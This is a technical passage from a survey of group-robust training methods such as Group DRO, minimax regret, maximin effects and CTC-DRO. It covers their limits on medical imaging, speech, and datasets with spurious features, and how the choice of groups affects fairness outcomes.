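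That finding suggested a simple remedy of cutting those parts out. The team trained one network to find the heart on the full image, cropped the image around it, and passed the crop to a second network trained on cropped images. They compared this with three methods that use only group membership: oversampling to draw Black and white subjects equally often, weighting the loss in inverse proportion to group size, and Group DRO. To make the gap large, they trained on 4,221 white subjects and only 15 Black subjects from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

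The table gives median Dice scores on new subjects from the same study, first for white subjects and then for Black subjects. A Dice score measures the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training method | Full images | Cropped images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.896, 0.846 | 0.959, 0.937 |
| Oversampling | 0.894, 0.891 | 0.958, 0.941 |
| Weighting by group size | 0.891, 0.831 | 0.951, 0.935 |
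| Group DRO | 0.893, 0.865 | 0.955, 0.943 |

On full images, Group DRO raised the score for Black subjects by 0.019 and slightly lowered the score for white subjects. Cropping alone raised the scores by 0.091 for Black subjects and 0.063 for white subjects. Both groups scored much higher with cropping than with Group DRO, and cropping required no group labels. Adding Group DRO to cropping brought a small further gain and gave Black subjects their highest score in the table.

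The comparison is somewhat unfair to Group DRO because the team trained it with a simpler loss. The standard segmentation loss includes a Dice term, which does not divide neatly into losses for individual examples. Cropping reduced the gap from 0.050 to 0.021, and the remaining difference was still statistically significant. Cropping also helped white subjects a great deal, so much of its benefit probably comes from making the task easier for everyone.

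Oddly, when the team cropped the images with the experts' own outlines, which should have been more precise, the scores were only 0.917 and 0.888. The team suggests that the network's outlines were too large, so the crops left in more of the surroundings. If so, some of the surroundings were useful and should have been kept.

Oversampling nearly eliminated the gap on full images, which is surprising with only 15 Black subjects to learn from. But that improvement did not carry over to another hospital. The team tested the networks on 84 patients with suspected high blood pressure at St Thomas' Hospital in London, 54 of them Black and 30 white. Compared with standard training on full images, oversampling lowered the score from 0.886 to 0.885 for white patients and from 0.879 to 0.872 for Black patients. With cropping, it raised the score from 0.917 to 0.928 for white patients and from 0.903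 to 0.920 for Black patients.

Cropping therefore improved the outlines for both groups at a new hospital, and it made oversampling useful there. The hospital test is weaker evidence about fairness, because the standard network had no significant gap on these patients, and with cropping alone the gap was slightly larger, at 0.014. The team did not report Group DRO's results at the hospital.

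## Comparing each group with the best loss it could reach

When noise or a missing feature keeps a group's loss high, no choice of parameters will bring it down. A worst-group objective still gives that group the most weight, which raises the other groups' losses. Suppose a constant prediction θ has a loss of 1 + θ² at clinic A and 4 + (θ − 1)² at clinic B. The worst-group solution, θ = 1, gives B its lowest possible loss, 4, but gives A a loss of 2, twice its minimum.

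A group's optimal loss is the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type could reach on it with the recorded features and labels. Here it is 1 for clinic A and 4 for clinic B. The excess loss is the group's loss minus its optimal loss, so at θ = 1 it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The largest excess loss is the larger of θ² and (θ − 1)², which is smallest at θ = 0.5, where each clinic has an excess loss of 0.25.

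Average-loss training also gives θ = 0.5, but only if the clinics are equal in size. If A had 90% of the patients, it would give θ = 0.1, with excess losses of 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B. Minimising the worst excess loss gives θ = 0.5 whatever the clinics' sizes.

### Calibration constants and minimax regret

Słowik and Bottou use the term calibration constants for numbers r_g that a developer subtracts from the group losses before taking the maximum:

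min_θ max_g (R_g(θ) − r_g).

Setting every r_g to zero gives the ordinary worst-group objective, and setting each r_g to the group's optimal loss gives the worst-excess-loss objective. The paper calls this second choice simple but computationally demanding, because it requires finding the best model for each group separately.

Excess loss is also called regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposed minimising the largest regret over a set of distributions. In their example, a model must estimate the mean of two groups and may answer only 0.3 or 0.6. In the quiet group, every value is 0.1. In the noisy group, half the values are 0 and half are 1, so the mean is 0.5.

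| Estimate | Loss, quiet group | Loss, noisy group | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-group objective selects an estimate of 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the quiet group's by 0.21. Noise that no estimate could remove accounts for 0.25 of the noisy group's loss. Subtracting each group's optimal loss removes that noise from the comparison, and the selected estimate becomes 0.3.

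To train this way, Group DRO only needs to multiply each group's weight at each step by exp(step size × excess loss) instead of exp(step size × loss). In an earlier example, losses of 0.2 and 0.9 with a step size of 0.5 moved two equal weights to 0.41 and 0.59. If the optimal losses were 0.05 and 0.85, the excess losses would be 0.15 and 0.05, and the weights would instead shift slightly toward the first group, to 0.51 and 0.49. Subtracting the optimal losses would not affect average-loss training, because it only shifts the average by a constant.

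Agarwal and Zhang also proved a guarantee for models trained on n examples. With high probability, the excess loss on every group is at most the smallest worst-case excess loss that any model in the class could achieve, plus an error that shrinks like 1/√n. So if a single model is nearly optimal for every group, training will find one that is nearly optimal too. The matching guarantee for the worst-group objective only limits each group's loss to roughly the smallest achievable worst-group loss. Suppose two groups have the same mean but variances of 1 and 4. Minimax regret then guarantees a loss close to 1 on the quieter group, while the worst-group objective guarantees only that the loss will not be much above 4. (It may of course do better than its guarantee.)

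The reweighting theorem still applies when constants are subtracted from the groups' losses. Agarwal and Zhang show that their solution also minimises the average loss on some mixture of the groups. At the clinics, the mixture changes from B alone to equal parts of A and B.

The regret criterion is not always better either. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example with three possible models, shown here with a small gap set to 0.01.

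| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects Y, which improves group 1's loss by 0.01 compared with Z but worsens group 2's by 0.50. Agarwal and Zhang accept that Z, the worst-group choice, is arguably right. The problem is that only X reaches group 1's optimal loss of 0, and X is the worst model for group 2. They suggest that this can happen in practice when the best models for different groups are very different, perhaps because of overfitting. A group's optimal loss is a good reference point only if a shared model could plausibly come close to it.

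### Measuring improvement over a constant prediction

An older statistical method compares the model with a predictor that gives everybody the average outcome, instead of with the best predictor. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) introduces an estimator that maximises the smallest explained variance in any group. Explained variance is the amount by which the model's mean squared error falls below that of predicting the average. Noise raises both errors equally, so it cancels out, as it does in excess loss.

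The two baselines can still give different models. In one example, the outcome depends on two independent features. The first has an effect of 1 in every group, while the second has an effect, η, that ranges evenly from −4 to 6 across groups. Fitting the pooled data gives coefficients of 1 and 1. Minimising the worst excess loss gives the same coefficients, because 1 is halfway between −4 and 6. The explained variance is then 2η, which ranges from 12 in the best group to −8 in the worst, where the model does worse than a constant prediction. The maximin coefficients are 1 and 0, which explain a variance of 1 in every group.

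Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the maximin coefficients are the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the groups' true coefficients. If some weighted average equals zero, the maximin model predicts a constant. They treat a constant prediction as a warning that an ordinary regression would probably be misleading.

The theorem also shows why the maximin method is robust to groups with unusual effects. Suppose a single feature has variance 1, and its effect is 1 in one group and 3 in another. The maximin coefficient is 1 and the minimax-regret coefficient is 2. Adding a third group with an effect of 11 leaves the maximin coefficient at 1 but moves the minimax-regret coefficient to 6. In the group where the true effect is 1, a coefficient of 6 has an excess loss of 25, compared with 1 for a constant prediction.

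*Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) describes the maximin effect as what all the groups have in common, leaving out effects that appear only in some. This is useful when the relation between features and outcome drifts over time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann predicted one-minute movements of the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of twelve financial prices. Ordinary least squares did much worse on later data than on the training data, even though it had over half a million training observations and only 60 coefficients. Most of its success on the training data came from the early years. The maximin model, which used three blocks of the training period as groups, performed more evenly and did better on the later data.

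The drawback of a maximin model is its caution, since it ignores a feature that helps greatly in nine groups and hurts slightly in the tenth. It also does not identify why an effect is common to all groups, so it would keep a shortcut that works in every training group.

### How wrong labels attract weight

Random label errors are a simple reason for optimal losses to differ between groups. Any method that gives more weight to high losses will emphasize the mislabeled examples. Suppose a classifier gives the true answer a probability of 0.95. Its cross-entropy is 0.05 if the recorded label is correct and 3.0 if it is wrong. This gap grows as the classifier improves. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 for a correct label and 4.6 for a wrong one.

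Methods that weight individual examples, such as CVaR, can concentrate on corrupted data. Group weights are less sensitive to corrupted examples, because each group loss averages over many examples. But if one group has more wrong labels than another, its average loss stays higher however good the model is.

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, argue that the quantity to minimise is the distance between the model's prediction h(x) and the true average label h₀(x) for people with features x. For squared error, the expected loss in a group splits into two parts:

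expected (h(x) − Y)² = expected (h(x) − h₀(x))² + average variance of Y given x.

The variance is constant for a single population, so minimising the loss also minimises the distance. When there are several groups, the variance may differ between them, so the maximum group loss depends on the noise as well as the distance. Hastings and colleagues show that, under squared error, minimising the worst distance from each group's best model in the class is the same as minimising the worst regret.

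Their contribution is a way to do this without first finding each group's optimal loss. Alongside the model h, they train an adversary f that looks for patterns in the model's errors. For each group, f maximises the expected value of

2(Y − h(x)) f(x) − f(x)².

The noise in Y averages out for any given x, so h₀(x) can replace Y. If d = h₀(x) − h(x), the expression becomes 2df − f², which equals d² − (d − f)². It reaches its maximum, d², when f = d. A sufficiently flexible adversary therefore measures the squared distance from h to h₀, even though nobody observes h₀ directly.

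The team tested this on CelebA's hair-colour task. They replaced half of the labels in the two largest groups, dark-haired women and dark-haired men, with coin flips. A quarter of the labels in these groups were then wrong, so even a model that recognised hair colour perfectly could not get its cross-entropy on them below 0.56. The table shows how many percentage points each group's accuracy was below the best for that group.

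| Method | Dark-haired women | Dark-haired men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 3.6 | 2.8 | 14.6 | 28.9 |
| Minimax regret | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Adversary | 4.7 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Group DRO was supposed to protect blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, but noise in other people's labels hurt this group most. Without the added noise, Group DRO's worst shortfall was also 10.0 points, so the noise accounts for the damage. On the clean labels, the adversary's worst shortfall was 13.3 points, slightly worse than Group DRO's. The adversary took about 7.5 hours to train on the clean data, compared with 12.5 for minimax regret, which first had to train a separate model for each of the four groups.

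Labels decided by coin flips are the easy case, because they favour neither answer. If the labels in one group are biased, h₀ has the same bias, and a model with no excess loss reproduces it.

### Speech recognition, where the scales differ

Group losses can also be incomparable because of how the loss function works. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) studied models that transcribe several languages, with each language as a group, using a standard speech loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A recording has many more time steps than its transcript has characters, and the model is not given the alignment between them. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the ways to align the recording with the transcript and takes the negative logarithm of the total.

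The probability of each alignment is a product with one factor per time step, so longer recordings usually have higher losses. If every factor were 0.99, a single alignment would contribute a loss of about 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 1,000. In one set of languages, Spanish had a high loss because many of its recordings were long, so Group DRO gave it extra weight even though it was among the languages the model transcribed best. Dividing the loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not solve the problem. Differences in sounds, speakers and recording conditions also affect the lowest loss the model can reach.

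Bartelds and colleagues say the ideal quantity would be length-adjusted excess loss. They did not estimate it because training extra models would take too much compute and they knew of no simple, reliable measure of how hard a language is to transcribe. Instead, they made two changes to Group DRO.

One is to build each batch from a single language, with about 50 seconds of audio in total, and to add up the losses in the batch. Every language's loss then covers the same amount of speech. The other is to divide the loss by the group's current weight q_g, plus a constant α, when updating the weights:

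new weight ∝ q_g × exp(step size × loss / (q_g + α)).

A high loss therefore adds less weight to a group that already has a large weight. If two groups had constant losses of 0.2 and 0.9, the standard rule would eventually move all the weight to the second group. Under the new rule with α = 0.1, the weights would settle at 0.12 and 0.88, where each group's q_g + α is proportional to its loss. As α grows, the rule approaches standard Group DRO.

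The team fine-tuned two pre-trained speech models, XLS-R and MMS, on five sets of six languages with an hour of speech per language, and repeated the test on two of the sets with all the available data. CTC-DRO had the lowest error on the worst language in all 14 comparisons and the lowest average error in 13. Its largest gain was on Cantonese, where the character error rate fell from 97.2% with ordinary training to 51.4%, a relative reduction of 47.1%. Its smallest was on Khmer, from 33.2% to 32.2%. Standard Group DRO raised the error on the worst language in seven comparisons and the average error in all 14.

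To separate the two changes, Bartelds and colleagues removed each in turn on the set with the largest gain among the equal-data comparisons. (Error rates can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.)

| Worst-language error, % | MMS | XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.0 | 114.8 |
| CTC-DRO | 57.5 | 71.5 |
| Without equal audio lengths | 84.6 | 115.2 |
| Without smoother weights | 102.1 | 194.2 |

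Both changes mattered, but the smoother weights mattered more, even though smoothing does not make the losses comparable. A language with a high unavoidable loss still gets too much weight, but it no longer gets nearly all of it. Under Group DRO, one language had nearly all the weight for long stretches of training, and the others were barely trained. Preventing that would help even if every language had the same optimal loss. Fodeh and colleagues also saw a benefit from steadier weights on medical messages, though a smaller one. The speech experiment is strong evidence that Group DRO can fail badly on this kind of data, but it does not show how much of the failure comes from differences in optimal loss.

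### Patients with different tests

Konti and colleagues estimate each group's optimal loss in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, a study of patients grouped by the tests they had. If two groups come from the same population and one has extra tests, the optimal loss for the group with extra tests can't be higher than the other's, because a model can ignore the extra results. It will often be lower, so a group with few tests may have a high loss that no amount of training could remove.

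The method gives each group its own encoder, a network that converts whatever tests the patients had into a common set of 64 numbers (on the medical data), and one shared network predicts the outcome from those numbers. An extra loss term pulls patients with the same outcome towards a common "anchor", whichever group they belong to. The team estimated each group's optimal loss by nested cross-validation:

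1. Divide the group's training patients into five parts and set one aside.
2. Use a second round of cross-validation on the other four parts to choose among 14 candidate models, including a constant prediction, linear models and small neural networks.
3. Train the chosen model on those four parts and measure its loss on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the five parts and average the losses.
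5. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is usually larger for smaller groups.

The second round of cross-validation scores the chosen model on patients who were not used to choose it. If the same patients were used for both, the estimate of a group's best reachable loss would be too low, because the chosen model is the one that happens to do best on them. The margin guards against an estimate that is too high, which would hide part of the group's excess loss.

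Konti's team proved that errors in estimating the groups' optimal losses matter only if they differ between groups. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the best model does not change. If the errors differ by at most s, the chosen model's worst excess loss is at most s above the lowest achievable. In the clinic example, if B's optimal loss were estimated as 3 instead of 4, minimising the worst apparent excess loss would give θ = 1, the same answer as using raw losses.

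The team used three datasets. NHANES is an American health survey of 17,005 adults, grouped by how much of the assessment they completed. Fed-Heart covers 920 heart patients at four hospitals. EMBED has 128,680 breast-imaging records, grouped by which views the clinic took. The task for EMBED is to classify breast density into four levels. The table gives the loss on the worst group.

| Method | NHANES | Fed-Heart | EMBED |
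|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, shared features only | 0.523 | 0.619 | not possible |
| Three methods for differing features | 0.561–0.606 | 0.562–0.591 | 2.442–3.685 |
| Team's network, average loss | 0.607 | 0.579 | 3.485 |
| Team's network, Group DRO | 0.547 | 0.589 | 1.049 |
| Team's network, excess loss | 0.541 | 0.558 | 1.057 |
| Full method, with anchors | 0.548 | 0.561 | 1.052 |

The most impressive result is on EMBED, where the full method's loss was 1.052 and the three competing methods had losses of 2.442 to 3.685. Accuracy on the worst group was about the same, at 62% for the full method and 61 to 65% for the others. Giving each of the four density levels a probability of 25% would produce a loss of only 1.39, so the competing methods must have been very confident in many of their wrong answers. The same network trained with ordinary Group DRO did just as well as the full method,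 so the improvement did not come from using excess loss.

On NHANES, Group DRO did best with only the features that all the groups shared. Konti and colleagues suggest that those features already contain most of the useful information. The estimated optimal losses were also close together, between 0.242 and 0.279, so using excess loss could correct little. When they gave each NHANES group a separate set of features to spread out the optimal losses, the full method had the lowest worst excess loss of the versions compared, but only narrowly (0.278 versus 0.284). They did not test whether that difference was statistically significant.

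Estimates are poor for small hospitals, and the margin meant to allow for this created the kind of uneven error that is a problem according to the theorem. In a version of Fed-Heart where no two hospitals shared a feature, the margin lowered the estimate by 0.210 (from 0.237 to 0.027) for the Swiss hospital, which had 123 patients, but by only 0.054 for Cleveland, which had 303. The full method's worst excess loss was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives. All these figures use the team's own estimates as the reference, so they are unreliable for the smallest hospitals.

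The theorem about extra tests helps to reveal a different problem in EMBED. One group of 65 records had both of the views available to a group of 73,040, plus a third, yet its estimated optimal loss was higher, at 0.897 compared with 0.624. Either the patients differed or, more likely, 65 records were too few to train a good model. Cross-validation measures what a training procedure achieves with the data it has, so it can count loss caused by a shortage of data as unavoidable. An excess-loss objective would then give less weight to a group even though more data could reduce its loss. The team used no margin on EMBED.

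The clearest evidence for training on excess loss comes from synthetic data, where the team could calculate the optimal losses. Every simulated patient came from the same population, and the groups differed only in which tests they had. The largest group, with 4,000 patients, had such noisy tests that its optimal loss was 1.01, only slightly better than the 1.10 from a constant prediction. The smallest group, with 100 patients, had all the tests and an optimal loss of 0.15. Group DRO concentrated on the largest group, which was already within 0.02 of its optimal loss, and left the smallest group 0.51 above its optimal loss. Training on excess loss reduced the worst excess loss to 0.39. In a version where the groups had no tests in common, it reduced the worst excess loss from 0.27 to 0.12.

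When the team made the group sizes even more unequal, with 20,000 patients in the largest and 30 in the smallest, the two objectives performed almost equally, at 0.67 and 0.65. The smallest group now had both the highest loss and the highest excess loss, so both objectives prioritized it. Excess loss helps when the group with the highest loss is not the one with the most room to improve and the optimal losses are known well enough to tell the difference.

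Language-model developers have chosen training data using reference losses that take less computation to obtain. DoReMi (2023), which Konti and colleagues cite as a precedent, runs Group DRO on the difference between the model's loss and a reference model's loss to decide how much text to take from each source. Using one reference model avoids training a separate model for every source, but the result then depends on how well the reference model performs on each source.

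### A group can reach its optimum and still be badly served

In the synthetic data, the patients with noisy tests had almost no excess loss, even though the model's predictions gave hardly any information about their condition. They came from the same population as the patients with all the tests, so better tests would have removed most of their loss. An excess-loss objective gives them little weight. This is sensible for training, because training cannot help them, but excess loss would be a poor guide to which patients most need a hospital's attention.

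Excess loss therefore separates the part of a group's loss that training could remove from the part that it couldn't, given the model type, features and labels. It does not identify what causes the second part. At clinic B, subtracting the optimal loss gives θ = 0.5 whether the meter is faulty or the patients really vary more. If the patients really vary more, the subtraction removes a real disadvantage from the objective.

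The part of a group's loss that training cannot remove still depends on people's choices about the model and the data. If the type of model suits a group badly, the group's excess loss can be zero even though a more flexible model would do much better. If a hospital orders fewer tests for some patients, that policy may raise their optimal loss.

Słowik and Bottou point out that choosing calibration constants amounts to stating what performance is acceptable for each group. Developers who set the constants to the optimal losses accept whatever performance the present data and type of model allow, so Słowik and Bottou want them to judge whether those losses are acceptable before training a shared model. They also recommend first deploying the model experimentally and examining the cases it handles worst, in case the original groups missed people at risk.

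## Choosing groups by who is harmed or by what causes the harm

The methods described so far all assume that the groups have already been chosen. A developer could choose the groups that show the gap, for example by grouping the data by sex if a model works less well for women. Research on chest X-rays shows how this obvious choice can fail.

### A gap between men and women on chest X-rays

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) compared how well networks detect disease in men and in women, using two large public X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert. For each disease, they trained networks on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, then tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

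In most cases, the networks did not do better on the sex that made up the majority of the training data, so the make-up of that data can't be the only cause of the gap. On the NIH images, networks detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men even when every patient in the training data was a woman. On CheXpert, they detected it better in women.

One theory was that breast tissue obscures part of the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped the bottom two fifths off every image, which left only the area above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax networks on one dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever dataset the network was trained on. They concluded that something specific to the datasets was responsible, but they did not know what.

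*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) offered a likely answer. It grouped images that had similar internal representations in the network and inspected the clusters with the best and worst predictions. The networks did badly on patients who had a pneumothorax but no chest drain, and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, so a network can use the drain as a sign of the disease. The networks gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had the disease.

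Drains were not equally common in men and women.

| Share of patients with a drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

The drain points to the right answer more often for men in the NIH data, but to the wrong answer more often for men in CheXpert, which would explain why the gap changed direction.

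To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues compared performance on men and women in two CheXpert test sets. The difference was significant when drains had their natural distribution (p < 0.001), but not when drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains account for much of the gap, though a non-significant difference may not be zero, and non-experts supplied many of the drain labels. Balancing the test set also does not stop the network from relying on drains.

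Balancing the training data by sex doesn't stop a model from using the drain as a clue either. Among men in CheXpert, a drain is 2.2 times as common in those with a pneumothorax as in those without one. Among women, it is 3.4 times as common. In any mixture of men and women, the ratio lies between those two numbers, so the drain still helps predict a pneumothorax.

The team found a second possible shortcut in images of atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. They labeled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without the disease, ECG wires appeared in 95% of the images from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, wires appeared in 50% of the images from the worst cluster and 99% of those from the best. The network therefore seems to use the wires to predict disease, but the team did not test whether this explains the gap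 between the sexes.

### An experiment with a known cause

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses datasets built to imitate the X-ray case. Each example has a label Y, a spurious attribute A and a second attribute S, all binary. A corresponds to the drain and S to the patient's sex.

| Dataset | Label Y | Spurious attribute A | Attribute S |
|---|---|---|---|
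| Handwritten digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | Mentions gender | Mentions religion |

In the training data, A matches Y for 95% of the examples with S = 0 and 80% of those with S = 1. Each attribute alone is evenly split between its two values. In the test data, all eight combinations of Y, A and S are equally common, so A does not help predict Y.

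A model that used only A would be 95% accurate for S = 0 and 80% accurate for S = 1 on data like the training data. A developer would see a 15-point gap between these groups and might well group by S, although S has nothing to do with the shortcut.

The team trained 306 models using ordinary training and four other methods. Two methods, Group DRO and resampling, change the weights of the groups. Resampling does this by drawing equally from every group. The third method gives each group its own output layer, and the fourth trains the network to represent different groups alike. The team applied each method with many groupings. The table shows the accuracy of Group DRO and resampling on the unbiased test data, averaged over the four datasets.

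| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse value of S | Gap along S |
|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| S | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| S and Y | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| A | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| Y | 0.696 | 0.077 |
| A and Y | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| A, Y and S | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by S was no better than grouping at random, even for reducing the gap along S. Grouping by A and Y halved that gap without using S. The drop from 0.705 to 0.694 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the averages do not show that grouping by S did harm. But across all four methods and four datasets, grouping by S lowered the overall AUC (how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones) in 10 of 16 cases.

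The evidence on accuracy is broader than the evidence on gaps. With average-loss training, the gap along S was 0.194 on the digits and 0.052 on the X-rays, but below 0.01 on the other two datasets. Those two had little gap to close, so the average improvement in the gap comes mostly from the digits. On the unbiased test data, a model that used only A would be right half the time for both values of S, so a gap appears only if the network relies on A more for one value of S than for the other.

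For the method with separate output layers, grouping by A alone worked better than any other grouping, and on the X-rays it raised the AUC by 0.07. Each output layer then learns only from examples with the same value of A, so it cannot use A to predict the label. Reweighting does not separate the examples, so it needs groups that combine A with Y.

### How close reweighting can get to unbiased data

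Training on a worst-group objective can only change how much each group counts. Alloula and colleagues therefore asked how close the best possible weights for a given set of groups could bring the training data to the unbiased data.

The two values of Y are symmetrical, so four shares describe the data.

| | Training data | A-and-Y groups weighted equally | Unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, A matches Y | 47.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
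| S = 0, A does not match | 2.5% | 10.0% | 25% |
| S = 1, A matches Y | 40.0% | 22.9% | 25% |
| S = 1, A does not match | 10.0% | 40.0% | 25% |

They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If u is a row's share of the unbiased data and w its share of the reweighted data, the divergence is the sum over the rows of u × ln(u/w). For the original training data this is

0.25 × [ln(0.25/0.475) + ln(0.25/0.025) + ln(0.25/0.4) + ln(0.25/0.1)]

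= 0.25 × (−0.642 + 2.303 − 0.470 + 0.916) = 0.527.

(The paper's notation puts the two distributions in the opposite order, which would give 0.344 here, but its published figures match the order above.)

Grouping by S and resampling the groups equally leaves the divergence at 0.527, because the two groups are already the same size. Group DRO could give more weight to S = 1, but even with all the weight there, A would still match Y in 80% of the examples. Moving weight away from an even split would also make one value of S more common than the other, which increases the divergence.

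Grouping by A alone does not help either. Among examples with A = 1, 87.5% have Y = 1, and changing the group's weight does not change that share. The same is true of grouping by Y alone, with the roles of A and Y reversed.

Grouping by A and Y separates the examples that follow the shortcut from those that contradict it. If all four groups have equal weight, A matches Y exactly half the time, and the divergence is

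0.25 × (−0.082 + 0.916 + 0.090 − 0.470) = 0.113.

The remaining divergence comes from S. After this reweighting, A still matches Y in 73% of the examples with S = 0 but in only 36% of those with S = 1, so a model could still use A and S together as a shortcut. Grouping by all three variables lets the developer give the eight combinations equal weight, which brings the divergence to zero. This fits the small further gain in the results, from 0.779 to 0.792.

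Across the datasets, the correlation between the lowest achievable divergence and performance on unbiased data was between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. But most groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mainly reflects whether a grouping can break the link between A and Y.

### Why label-by-background groups work on Waterbirds

The same reasoning explains the success of Group DRO on Waterbirds. If the developer had grouped the pictures by background alone, the land group would be 98% landbirds and the water group 85% waterbirds. Reweighting these two groups would not change either percentage, so the background would still predict the type of bird well. Grouping by type of bird alone would leave 95% of each type on its usual background.

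The developer can give each of the four combinations of bird and background a weight of one quarter. Landbirds and waterbirds then have equal weight on each background, so the background doesn't help predict the bird. Group DRO doesn't aim for equal weights, but it minimizes the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups, including this one. If a model relied on the background, its loss would be high on the two small groups, and group DRO would raise their weights.

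This mixture is available only because the designers already knew that the background does not affect the type of bird, and so combined the background with the label.

If most of the useful information is in the choice of groups, weighting the groups equally might do nearly as well as a worst-group objective. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained more than 5,000 models on five image datasets and found that equal balancing had higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO on four of them. On Waterbirds, equal balancing reached 88.1% and Group DRO 85.7%. Sagawa's team had found the opposite on Waterbirds, so neither method is clearly better. Both depend on the same groups, and both do far better than average-loss training in most of these comparisons.

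### Groups that mix the shortcut with its exceptions

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, call a set of groups clean if each group contains only one combination of label and spurious attribute. They call it imperfect if the groups mix these combinations so that no weights can remove the spurious correlation.

Their example has two groups, each with equal numbers of examples with A = 0 and A = 1. The table gives the share of those examples that have Y = 0.

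| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Group 2 | 100% | 50% |

Let q be the weight on group 1. Among examples with A = 0, the share with Y = 0 is 0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.5q. Among examples with A = 1, that share is 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.5q. The two shares differ by 0.5 for any q. Giving more weight to one group's exceptions to the shortcut also gives more weight to the examples in that group that follow it.

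Zhou and colleagues tested this on three tasks. For CelebA, they built two conflicting groups, one in which every man had dark hair and one in which every woman did. They also built conflicting groups for MultiNLI, the task of judging how two sentences are related. The third task, classifying tweets as abusive, hateful, spam or normal, is the most realistic. Its imperfect groups were the writers' dialects as predicted by a classifier, and its clean groups combined dialect with the label. The table gives accuracy on the worst clean group in per cent.

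| Training method | CelebA | MultiNLI | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 40.1 | 70.8 | 34.3 |
| Group DRO, clean groups | 86.1 | 77.9 | 56.0 |
| Group DRO, imperfect groups | 42.9 | 69.7 | 35.2 |
| GC-DRO, imperfect groups | 82.9 | 75.3 | 48.4 |

With imperfect groups, Group DRO lost nearly all its advantage over average-loss training. A developer worried about speakers of a minority dialect might naturally group the tweets by dialect, but that grouping gained only about one point.

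The last row shows the team's own remedy, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO). It weights groups as before but also gives extra weight to the highest-loss examples in each group. This can separate the exceptions from the examples around them without labels for the spurious attribute.

The remedy lowered average accuracy from 95.9% to 89.3% on CelebA and from 79.7% to 72.0% on the tweets, compared with average-loss training. Weighting individual examples by their loss also brings back the risk of giving more weight to mislabeled examples. The team chose each method's settings by its accuracy on clean groups in a validation set, so someone still had to label the spurious attribute for some of the data.

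### Groups that nobody included

A developer may also leave out a group entirely. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that any division of the population into two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either the average-loss model also solves the worst-group problem for the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem does worse on the omitted group than the average-loss model does.

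The proof starts from the fact that the average-loss model has the lowest weighted average of the group losses. If the worst-group solution for all the groups has different group losses, it must do worse than the average-loss model on at least one group, because otherwise its weighted average would be lower. Leaving that group out of the objective removes the only explicit limit on its loss.

In the earlier example, average-loss training selected a model with error rates of 2% on the large group and 40% on the small group over one with 4% and 10%. If the developer leaves the large group out of the worst-group objective, training with that objective selects the second model, and the large group's error rises from 2% to 4%.

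That satisfies the theorem but gives little cause for concern, because the objective would have selected the second model even with both groups included. The group used in the proof is never the one that average-loss training serves worst, unless all the groups are tied. The theorem shows that an omitted group has no guarantee of protection, which is a much weaker claim than that omission usually hurts people who are already badly served.

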